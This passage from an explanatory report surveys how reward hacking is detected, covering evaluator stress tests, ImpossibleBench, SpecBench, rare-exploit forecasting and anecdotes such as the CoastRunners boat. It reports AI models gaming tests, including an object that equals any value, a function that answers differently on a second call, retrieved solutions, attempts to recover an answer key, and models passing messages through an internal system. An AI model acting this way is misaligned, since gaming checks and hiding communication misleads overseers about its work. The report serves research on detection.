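Every detector did poorly on at least one task, and one did slightly worse than guessing on COVID-19. The samples are also tiny. The first task has only 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of problematic and acceptable agents, so 81.0 per cent means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly.

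Pan and colleagues also report F1, a combination of precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of problems that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On the first task, all three detectors reached an F1 of 0.824 at their best threshold. Flagging all ten agents would give the same F1, with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1.

These detectors measure how much an agent differs from a trusted one, not whether it cheats. If the trusted agent is mediocre, an honest agent that has found a better strategy will also differ from it. The detectors don't need video, but they need a trusted agent and both agents' action probabilities, and a training curve contains neither.

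### Changing what should not matter

A detector can also test the evaluator. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* starts from the idea that a deserved score should survive changes that do not affect quality. For a language model's answer, the software turns bullet points into paragraphs or removes headings, then asks the judge, usually another language model, to score the answer again. It does this in five ways and calls the average loss of points Δ_format. It also makes five versions that paraphrase the content or extract its main points but keep the format, which gives Δ_content. The warning number is

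G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The software flags an answer when G exceeds a threshold, normally 0.6. In one published example of a good answer, the losses were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, so G was 0.35.

The formula can give values of G outside the range of 0 to 1 that the researchers state. In the published example of an exploit, Δ_format was 0.31 and Δ_content was −0.12, because the altered content scored higher than the original, so G ≈ 1.6. G can also be mostly noise for a sound answer, because a careful paraphrase should not change the answer's quality much either, and both losses can then be close to zero.

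The researchers tested a combined system on 1,200 human-labelled cases from tasks such as summarising and following instructions. The system also tracked how well the judge agreed with human raters and checked the model's reasoning. The headline figures are 74.2 per cent precision and 78.6 per cent recall, but other tables in the study give 71.7 and 75.2 per cent for the full system. The headline pair is identical to the result for summaries judged by GPT-4. If the lower pair is right and 17 per cent of outputs are exploits, the system would flag about 180 of every 1,000 outputs. About 50 of those flags would be wrong, and the system would miss about 40 exploits.

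In training runs with ten checkpoints, the system raised a flag a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over a run, and the detector flagged the fall at the fourth checkpoint. Calculating that correlation requires fresh human ratings, so the warning did not come from the judge's scores alone. A flag at the fourth checkpoint also seems to conflict with the study's protocol, in which the first five checkpoints are reserved for calibration and the detector raises no alarms.

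The stress test works only for exploits that depend on format. It caught 11 to 18 per cent of answers that relied on invented facts, flattery or false citations, because these tricks still work when the layout changes. Tracking agreement with human raters caught 67 to 71 per cent of these answers.

### Detectors that see only the reward

The same study tested six detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes of reinforcement-learning agents from 15 environments. Together, the detectors reached 78.4 per cent precision and 81.7 per cent recall. As the researchers describe them, none of the six changes the environment and tracks the score, so these results are not evidence for the stress test.

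Two of the detectors need little more than the reward. One looks for odd reward statistics, including sudden changes. The other flags any score above

Q₃ + 3 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the scores, or below a matching lower limit. If honest scores have quartiles of 4,000 and 6,000, the upper limit is 12,000. This works only if the limit comes from honest episodes. In the Q*bert run with the blinking platforms, 8 of the 30 test episodes triggered the bug, which is enough to pull up the upper quartile. A limit calculated from those 30 episodes would be around 3 million, and the detector would flag nothing.

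These two detectors contributed little. Removing the first lowered the system's F1 from 0.800 to 0.792, and removing the second lowered it to 0.789. Removing either of the two detectors that compare the reward with the true objective lowered it to about 0.76. The researchers could build the latter two because they had written a formula for the true objective in every environment. A designer with such a formula could have trained the agent on it, unless it took too much computation to evaluate at every step.

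Sudden jumps were also less common than the famous cases suggest. In 67 per cent of the cases the exploit emerged gradually, in 24 per cent it appeared suddenly, and in 9 per cent it came and went. A detector that flags only sudden jumps would miss most of these exploits.

Of 50 false alarms the researchers examined, 42 per cent were legitimate new strategies. In one, a Half Cheetah agent tried running backwards early in training, which eventually led to a 12 per cent gain in energy efficiency. Among 50 missed exploits, the largest group was subtle ones that stayed below the threshold.

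One of the detectors also flagged the Tetris pause, with a confidence of 0.91, because the pause button appeared unusually often in the sequence of actions.

### Looking for exploits while they are rare

In 2026, EleutherAI, an AI research group, looked for warning signs that appear before a model exploits its evaluator often enough for anyone to notice. The researchers used coding problems with deliberately faulty evaluators, such as one that accepted any program whose comments contained a certain phrase. A second, secure evaluator checked whether the program really worked, so software could confirm each exploit.

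At the first checkpoint, the model exploited these problems in only about 3 of every 10,000 attempts. Counting such rare events directly takes many attempts, so the researchers used importance sampling, which makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Train a copy of the model on exploits, without any text that explains the reasoning behind them.
2. Let the copy write out its reasoning on new problems, and keep the opening words from cases where it exploits the evaluator.
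3. Make the original model continue from those words, and count its exploits.
4. Multiply each exploit by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would write the opening words itself and q is the probability that the copy would.

Suppose the copy writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts and the original writes it once in 100,000. Each exploit then counts as 1/1,000 of an exploit. If 20 per cent of continuations are exploits, the estimated natural rate is 0.2 × 1/1,000, or one in 5,000.

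The estimates were very poor early on. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, about 100,000 times too low. At one later checkpoint, where the measured rate was 0.35, it gave 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. The early estimates failed because most early exploits looked accidental. At the checkpoint labelled 15, 35 of the 56 exploits came after reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The borrowed openings led the model towards deliberate exploits, so the method missed the more common kind.

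The estimate's trend was more useful than its level. The researchers used the steepness of its rise to predict whether the model would eventually use a given type of exploit in more than 10 per cent of its attempts. The method ranked 90 per cent of pairs correctly with the first two checkpoints and all of them with the first three. With openings written by Claude, a model from another family, it ranked only 27 and 52 per cent correctly.

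This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It had 16 cases, of which 10 were negative, and 8 of those 10 came from models that had never been trained on exploits. The researchers also taught the exploits by showing the model examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model has to discover them. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. It also requires examples of the exploits to look for, so it might miss an exploit that nobody has thought of.

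In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to warn of exploits before the main run begins. They found that the initial rate of exploits does not by itself determine when exploits become dominant, and that this point varies even between repeated runs with the same settings. Their simulator therefore learns from a handful of smaller runs to predict a range for that point. They used it to find orderings of the training problems that allowed 96.6 per cent more training before exploits became dominant. The method needs runs in which software has already detected exploits, so it forecasts known exploits and does not discover new ones.

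### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

A tester can avoid having to predict an honest score by making it zero. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they altered a single expected value, so the test might expect 5 when the instructions imply that a function should return 4. In the other version they kept the correct test and added a contradictory one, so the same call had to return both 4 and 5.

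The researchers told the models to follow the instructions even when the tests contradicted them, and not to modify the tests. A model that obeys scores zero, so any pass is a flag, and the pass rate measures how often a model exploits the tests. A check against a hardware limit can miss cheating, because a slow GPU kernel can cheat and still stay within the limit.

The method depends on the tasks being impossible. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter the tests. They then checked each altered task from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, by running the benchmark's original solution and an empty one, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8 per cent of the tasks with a single altered value and 3.4 per cent of the contradictory ones because one of the two solutions passed. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, because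 it has no standard solutions.

The table gives the results for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Tasks | Conditions | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one altered value | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions, with the option to stop and ask for human help | 9% |
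| LiveCodeBench, one altered value | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |

The exploit rate depends on the wording and the set-up as well as on the model. Strict instructions nearly eliminated exploits on the short puzzles but had much less effect on the larger repairs. The option to ask for help lowered o3's rate from 49 to 12 per cent but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero but also hurt performance on the normal tasks.

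Like o3 in METR's tests, GPT-5 created an object that equaled any text it was compared with, so two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how often a test called it and returned a different answer the second time.

Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models records of successful exploits and asked them to spot the cheating. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where some programs came with plausible excuses, such as "backward compatibility" for the wrong behaviour. The passing score alone flagged every case. It does not show intent, though, since a model may have misunderstood a confusing task.

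An impossible task measures a model's tendency to exploit tests under particular conditions, so it also cannot show whether the model earned a good score on a normal task honestly. Someone checking a specific result still has to examine that result or add a few impossible tests to the same job.

### When the reward rises and another measure falls

Ofria could predict that his Avida curve should stay flat. In most training runs, though, the reward is supposed to rise, so a detector has to compare it with an independent measure.

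Developers who train a language model on a reward model often plot the reward alongside the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Leo Gao and colleagues found that quality starts to fall beyond a certain divergence, but *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the two curves don't show when this happens. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* suggests that the divergence curve can miss the decline because a model can adopt a simple trick, such as a flattering tone, without moving far from its original outputs. The survey mentions an alternative, the Cluster Separation Index, which looks for outputs that lie far from the usual ones in the reward model's internal representation and therefore requires access to the model's internals.

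*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a model to reason, includes a graph of training with a reward model meant to make answers more helpful. As training continued, the reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. In the final training stage, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward exploits.

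The graph is a good reason to investigate, but it does not confirm an exploit, because a model trained on general conversation may get worse at programming while its conversation improves. DeepSeek attributes the fall to biases in the reward model but does not describe the answers that earned too much reward, or say whether someone noticed the graph or the answers first.

The same paper reports a jump that would trigger a false alarm. At step 8,200 of another run, the model's performance and the length of its answers rose sharply, just after DeepSeek had doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (word fragments). A detector would need a log of such changes to classify the jump correctly.

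Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, turn the gap between two curves into one number. They assume that late in training each reward approaches its plateau exponentially, so that the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). They estimate λ separately for the training problems and for problems held back from training, and calculate

ρ = λ_held-out / |λ_training|.

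If the remaining distance halves every 100 steps in training but every 400 steps on the held-out problems, ρ is 0.25. A value near 1 means the curves rise together, and Ghosh and colleagues treat a value near 0 as a sign of an exploit.

Ghosh and colleagues trained three small models on school mathematics problems, sampling either 4 or 16 answers to each problem. With 4 answers, ρ stayed below 1 throughout training for two of the models. With 16 answers, ρ stayed near 1 for the third model during the middle 80 per cent of training. However, the reward checked the final answer against the correct one, and they do not describe an exploit in any of the answers. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns its training problems better than new ones, would produce the same signal. They also measured held-out performance only every 100 steps, which they blame for noisy curves in the runs with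 4 answers. Near the end of training, λ_training approaches zero and ρ can shoot up for no meaningful reason.

A hidden test can serve the same purpose for finished programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The warning number is

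gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The gaps could distinguish good programs from bad ones, but the visible test scores could not, because nearly all agents passed almost all of those tests. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

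Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A program whose parts work separately but fail together may be a genuine attempt with bugs. Weaker models had larger gaps, as expected if lack of skill caused much of the gap. Only reading the code can distinguish a memorised table from a badly designed program.

Hidden tests can also make an exploit harder to see in the scores. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a competitive programming model whose developers read 700 of its outputs and found exploits in 60, mostly programs with the sample answers written into them. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test and the other also contained a correct solution, so the benchmark score contained almost no unearned points for a detector to find.

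## How often a number was enough without a picture

Studies of automatic detectors can report success rates because the researchers already know which runs contain exploits. For older cases, the only evidence is the accounts of the people involved, but Lehman and colleagues collected enough of these for a rough count of how many exploits were noticed because of a number, and how often someone then had to watch the behaviour. The count below is this report's own and relies on the wording of their article, so another reader might classify some cases differently.

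### The rules of the count

The count covers their sections on misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging, which contain 11 anecdotes. Several anecdotes describe more than one exploit, so each episode counted here is one trick or fault under one scoring rule. Krcah's static towers and flipping poles are two episodes because he changed his measure of height in between. Ofria's organisms evaded two versions of his test, but he was enforcing the same rule both times, so they count once. Punch's carbon atoms also count once, since the physicists patched their model without changing what it scored. This gives 21 episodes.

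An episode is number-first if Lehman and colleagues describe someone noticing a score, a curve or a training time before looking at the behaviour. It is picture-first if they describe someone noticing the behaviour, a layout or a drawing before anything looked wrong in the numbers. A high score alone does not make an episode number-first, because nearly every exploit has one. Reading code or a list of simulated forces does not count as looking at the behaviour.

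| Noticed first | Confirmed | Episodes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Without watching | GenProg's deleted files; Avida's organisms that played dead; Feldt's brake controllers | 3 |
| A number | By watching | Krcah's flipping poles; OSCAR-6's dead motor | 2 |
| Possibly a number | Varies | Tic-tac-toe moves that crashed opponents; networks that ignored food and poison; very thick lenses; Q*bert's blinking platforms | 4 |
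| A picture | By looking at the layout | Underground rock layouts | 1 |
| Not stated | Mostly not stated | Sims's falling walkers, twitching swimmers and self-striking jumpers; Krcah's static towers; GenProg's empty lists and sleeping programs; overlapping carbon atoms; Cheney's vibrating robots; NERO's wall-walkers; Q*bert's baiting of Coily; the robot arm with the locked gripper | 11 |

In five episodes, a number clearly provided the first clue, and the researchers confirmed three of them without watching anything. OSCAR-6 is the weakest example of the five because its slow training revealed a broken motor, not a reward exploit. The locked gripper was not clearly an exploit either. Excluding both, the count is four out of 19.

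In all five episodes, the number started the search, but researchers had to investigate further to find out what was wrong. In three, they did so without watching anything. Those three involved repaired software, self-copying programs and a simulation that produced lists of forces and speeds, so there was not much to watch. The other two involved simulated bodies, and in both the researchers looked at the body to find the problem. The share of cases solved without a picture therefore depends heavily on which systems people happened to be working on.

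### The doubtful cases

Lehman and colleagues first say that an immediate, very distant move won many games in the tic-tac-toe contest, and then that "the reason turned out to be" the opponents' crashes. They do not mention anyone finding the wins suspicious. Their account sounds as if someone noticed the wins and then looked for an explanation, but they may only have chosen to tell it in that order.

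The researchers who studied food and poison were surprised to find networks that scored well with almost no connections. They wanted good scores, so a good score was odd only because the network was so small. They could have seen the size in a table or a drawing. A closer analysis revealed the trick.

In the lens case, Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses. An earlier study had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible, and the evolved design beat them by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The score alone was an obvious reason to check the design. Lehman and colleagues give the score before the thickness, but they do not say which the team noticed first. The thickness is also a number, and anyone who read the design's specifications would have seen it.

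Q*bert is a doubtful case. The score of nearly a million was extraordinary in 2018, but the researchers may have found the blinking platforms while routinely watching their agents.

If all four count as episodes that began with a number, the total rises from five to nine of the 21, or from 24 to 43 per cent. Between three and six episodes (14 to 29 per cent) began with a number and needed no watching. The upper figure adds the lenses, the networks and the tic-tac-toe program, although there is no record of how the students found the crashes. Lenat's account of Eurisko, which is outside the collection, would add another case that began with a number, since his team examined the heuristic H59 because of its high Worth.

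These ranges include only what the wording supports. Any of the 11 episodes with no stated first clue could also have begun with a number, and if all did, the total would be 20 of 21.

Some of the counting rules also affect the totals slightly. Splitting the Avida and carbon episodes in two would give 23 episodes. A number would be the first clue in at least six of them, because Ofria's replication rates kept rising after his first repair.

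### Why the range is not a frequency

Researchers found between a quarter and two-fifths of the exploits in these anecdotes from numbers, but the share among all exploits could be different. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories of surprise, which they define as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. Exploits that are caught routinely don't surprise anyone, so nobody submits them. This applies both to a program that rejects every creature that exceeds a speed limit and to a researcher who watches ten videos every Friday and regularly finds a creature falling over.

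How the organisers chose among submissions could also have shifted the proportions. Suppose 60 submissions described exploits, 20 found from numbers and 40 from pictures. If the organisers accepted ten of each, number-first discoveries would make up half of the published collection but only a third of the submissions. A preference for funny videos would instead lower their share. The article does not describe the rejected submissions, so a reader cannot correct for either bias.

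The table contains only one picture-first episode, but that count is probably misleading for a similar reason. A strange number makes a good opening because the reader wants to know what caused it. If a researcher saw a creature topple over on the screen, there is less to tell, and the writer may describe the toppling without saying how it was noticed. Some of the 11 unstated cases probably began with someone seeing the behavior on screen, although that is a guess.

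Memories are also less reliable after ten or twenty years, and papers written at the time don't help much because they usually leave out failed experiments. Lehman and colleagues add that reviewers often punish researchers who include them.

Even a random sample of 21 would be small. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 11 to 45 per cent for 5 of 21, and from about 24 to 63 per cent for 9 of 21. The episodes are also not independent. Ten come from four projects (GenProg, Q*bert, and the creatures of Sims and of Krcah), so one researcher's habit of checking the scores first, or the videos first, could affect several entries.

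Finally, the anecdotes include only exploits that somebody discovered. This gap is the hardest to fill, because the undiscovered exploits are likely to differ from the known ones in having ordinary scores and ordinary-looking behaviour.

Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised. It could also record what each researcher noticed first, ideally within days of the event. The survey would still rely on self-reports and miss undiscovered exploits, but it would avoid selecting the most entertaining stories.

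### Krakovna's list has no column for discovery

Victoria Krakovna's list of exploits is larger than the Lehman collection, but it is not a better basis for a count because it does not record how anyone found them. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the copy of her list, has columns for the title, a description, a video or image, the authors and the sources, but none for a score or a training curve.

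The short descriptions also omit clues found in the longer accounts. The entry on Krcah's poles describes the flip but not the tenfold improvement that surprised him. The entry on Avida mentions that the researcher discovered the trick, but not the rising replication rates that led him to it. Feldt's entry gives the perfect score but not his suspicion. The list's source for GenProg's deleted files is Weimer, whose slides omit the sudden appearance of many perfect programs. Someone who knew these cases only from the list could not classify any of them as number-first.

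A later, more structured version of the list, reposted as *Goal Misgeneralisation*, divides most cases into an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. These fields help explain why an exploit earned points, but they still do not cover how it was discovered.

When an entry doesn't say how an exploit was discovered, a writer can easily fill the gap with a plausible guess. If the entry mentions a perfect score, the writer may assume that the score revealed the exploit. If the only source is a video, as with the creature that was supposed to cling to the ceiling and instead slipped out of the simulated room, the writer may assume that its maker saw it happen. Adding a column for how each exploit was discovered, with the values "number", "picture" and "not known", would prevent much of this guessing, provided that "not known" was the default.

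### Genuine results that looked impossible

A number can also look suspicious when nothing is wrong. The Lehman collection contains several genuine results that exceeded what the researchers thought possible, though it describes the team suspecting an exploit in only one of these cases.

That team was testing EC-Star, a system for running evolution on many computers, on the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer is a switch that uses control signals to select which of several input signals to forward. The system evolved a solution with fewer rules than the task seemed to require. Babak Hodjat and the other experimenters expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but they tested the solution on every possible input and it was always correct.

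The explanation was the order in which the software applied the rules. Suppose that a single control signal C decides whether to forward X or Y, and that all signals are 0 or 1. If the order must not matter, the switch needs four rules:

- If C is 1 and X is 1, output 1.
- If C is 1 and X is 0, output 0.
- If C is 0 and Y is 1, output 1.
- If C is 0 and Y is 0, output 0.

If the software stops at the first rule that applies, three rules are enough. The first and third stay as they are, and the last becomes "otherwise, output 0". Evolution had found shorter rule sets like this, so the experimenters' minimum was wrong for their own software. They could check this without watching anything because the number of cases was finite. For example, a switch with two control signals and four inputs has only 2⁶ = 64 cases.

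Another team, led by Laura Grabowski, evolved digital organisms that followed a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense food beneath them and the direction of the next turn, but not the end of the trail. They earned points for covering the trail and lost some for stepping off it, so the best strategy seemed to be going one step too far and accepting a small penalty. But one run achieved a perfect score. The researchers analysed the organism and found that it counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end.

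Lehman and colleagues classify this as a legitimate solution, but it resembles the food-and-poison exploit. The networks relied on food and poison always alternating, and the organism apparently relied on the trail always having the same length. An organism that stops after a fixed number of steps would presumably fail on a longer trail. The alternating order spoiled an experiment about learning, but Grabowski's team wanted organisms that could follow the trail, and this one did. Whether a perfect score is a false alarm can therefore depend as much on the purpose of the experiment as on the behaviour.

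In a third case, Antoine Cully and colleagues were preparing a six-legged robot to cope with broken legs. They used an algorithm that looks for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touches the ground. If each foot had five levels, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, far too many to watch. The researchers assumed the algorithm would find no gait for the combination in which all six feet stay off the ground. When it found one, they watched the video and saw the robot walking upside down on its elbows. The gait was useful even though it looks like a loophole, because the aim was to collect many different ways of walking, and a robot with six damaged feet could use this one.

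An early success can also be genuine. Feldt was right to distrust programs that solved his braking problem almost at once. But when Tom Ray built Tierra, an early system of self-copying programs, he expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. The first time it ran without crashing, it produced a complex ecology, including parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves.

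Suspicion can also delay a discovery. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, worked on a simulation in which organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers increased the penalty for secreting it, most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some consistently kept them. Frénoy examined the genomes by hand and found that the surviving secretion genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. He thought this was probably an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature.

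### Exploits with ordinary-looking scores

Other exploits produced high scores that didn't look suspicious. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used evolution to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each proposed structure by a standard geological criterion based on how well the waves lined up. The scores were very high, and the team was delighted until an expert looked at the proposed layouts and rejected them as absurd. Lehman and colleagues describe them as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

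A simplified example shows how a wrong layout can fit the echoes. An echo from a flat layer returns after

t = 2d / v,

where d is the depth and v is the speed of sound in the rock above. A layer 1,000 metres down returns an echo after one second if the speed is 2,000 metres per second. So does a layer 1,500 metres down if the speed is 3,000. Measurements from several positions can separate these two, but a complicated pile of rocks offers many more ways to fit the same data. No upper limit on the score would have helped, because the true layout should score highly as well. The expert recognised the error from knowing what rock normally looks like.

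Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a similar case, although Lehman and colleagues count it as a legitimate solution. Thompson wanted a chip that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations he had a perfect one. He had hoped for this result, so the score didn't look suspicious. When he investigated, he found that the circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip. Disabling some parts that weren't connected to the main circuit still affected its performance. Testing the design on a second chip would have revealed the problem through a lower score, even if nobody understood the circuit.

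The CoastRunners boat is the best-known exploit with a modest score. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the team had included the game in an internal racing benchmark. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, but the team assumed that a good score would reflect a good race. The agent circled endlessly and scored only 20 per cent above the human average, which could be mistaken for ordinary success.

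The most a boat can earn by completing the course normally was a better limit than the human average, and OpenAI notes that the agent exceeded that too. Suppose that human players average 1,000 points and that the course has 44 targets worth 25 points each, which a racing boat can hit once. A boat completing the course normally could then earn at most 1,100 points, so it could not reach the agent's 1,200. Someone who had added up the targets in advance could have flagged the score without a video. Clark and Amodei do not say whether anyone did.

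Progress along the course would have been an even more useful number. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward, meaning extra points that guide an agent towards the real goal, although in OpenAI's account they were simply the game's own score. A shaping reward can change which strategy is best unless it is potential-based. In its simplest form, a potential-based reward for moving from position s to position s′ is

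F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ measures progress. When a boat returns to its starting position, these rewards add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. Even if the designers keep the original score, they can plot Φ beside it. The boat's score would have risen steadily while its progress went up and down and never reached the finish.

Many recent exploits by language models are just as hard to detect from the scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software. A second AI model read the runs and judged that in 63 per cent of the successful repairs, the first model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A retrieved repair passes the tests just as a genuine one does. Rogero does not say whether an unexpected score prompted the audit.

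Failed attempts are even less visible. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Anthropic documented 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key. Sixteen failed, so at most two could have raised the score.

Some exploits are discovered without a score or a picture. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another, and that the company noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026.

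### How much a flag is worth

An invented example shows how a warning can be usually right and still miss most exploits. Suppose a laboratory completes 1,000 runs. Ten contain exploits, and three of those score far above the previous record. One of the 990 runs without exploits also scores far above it, because of a real breakthrough. A rule that flags such scores would flag four runs, three of them correctly, but miss seven of the ten exploits.

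The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which updates the odds that a run contains an exploit:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of exploits flagged / share of honest runs flagged).

The odds before are 10 to 990. The rule flags 30 per cent of exploits and one in 990 honest runs, so the odds after a flag are

(10 / 990) × 0.3 / (1 / 990) = 3,

or three to one. The flag has raised the probability of an exploit from 1 per cent to 75 per cent.

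Of the 996 runs without a flag, seven contain exploits. If someone checks a run only for implausible scores and finds none, the chance that it contains an exploit falls only slightly, from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

Different assumptions change these figures considerably.

| Situation | Exploits in 1,000 runs | Exploits flagged | Honest runs flagged | Flags that are right | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
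| Original example | 10 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 7 |
| More honest breakthroughs | 10 | 3 | 6 | 33% | 7 |
| Lower threshold for a flag | 10 | 6 | 24 | 20% | 4 |
| Exploits ten times as common | 100 | 30 | 1 | 97% | 70 |

In a fast-moving field, honest runs often set records, so more flags are false. Lowering the threshold catches more exploits but also flags many more honest runs for people to inspect. That may still be worthwhile, since checking 30 runs is much easier than checking 1,000. When exploits are common, almost every flag is correct, but the number of missed exploits also grows. At the rate in Cursor's audit, a reviewer should read a sample of the successful runs regardless of their scores.

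Undiscovered exploits can also distort a count based on anecdotes. Suppose that, in the same example, people in the laboratory watch some videos and find two of the seven exploits that the rule missed, and nobody ever finds the other five. The laboratory then knows of five exploits, three of which it found from a number. That is a share of 60 per cent, although only 30 per cent of all the exploits were found from a number. If nobody had watched any videos, the laboratory would know of only those three exploits, and the share would be 100 per cent.
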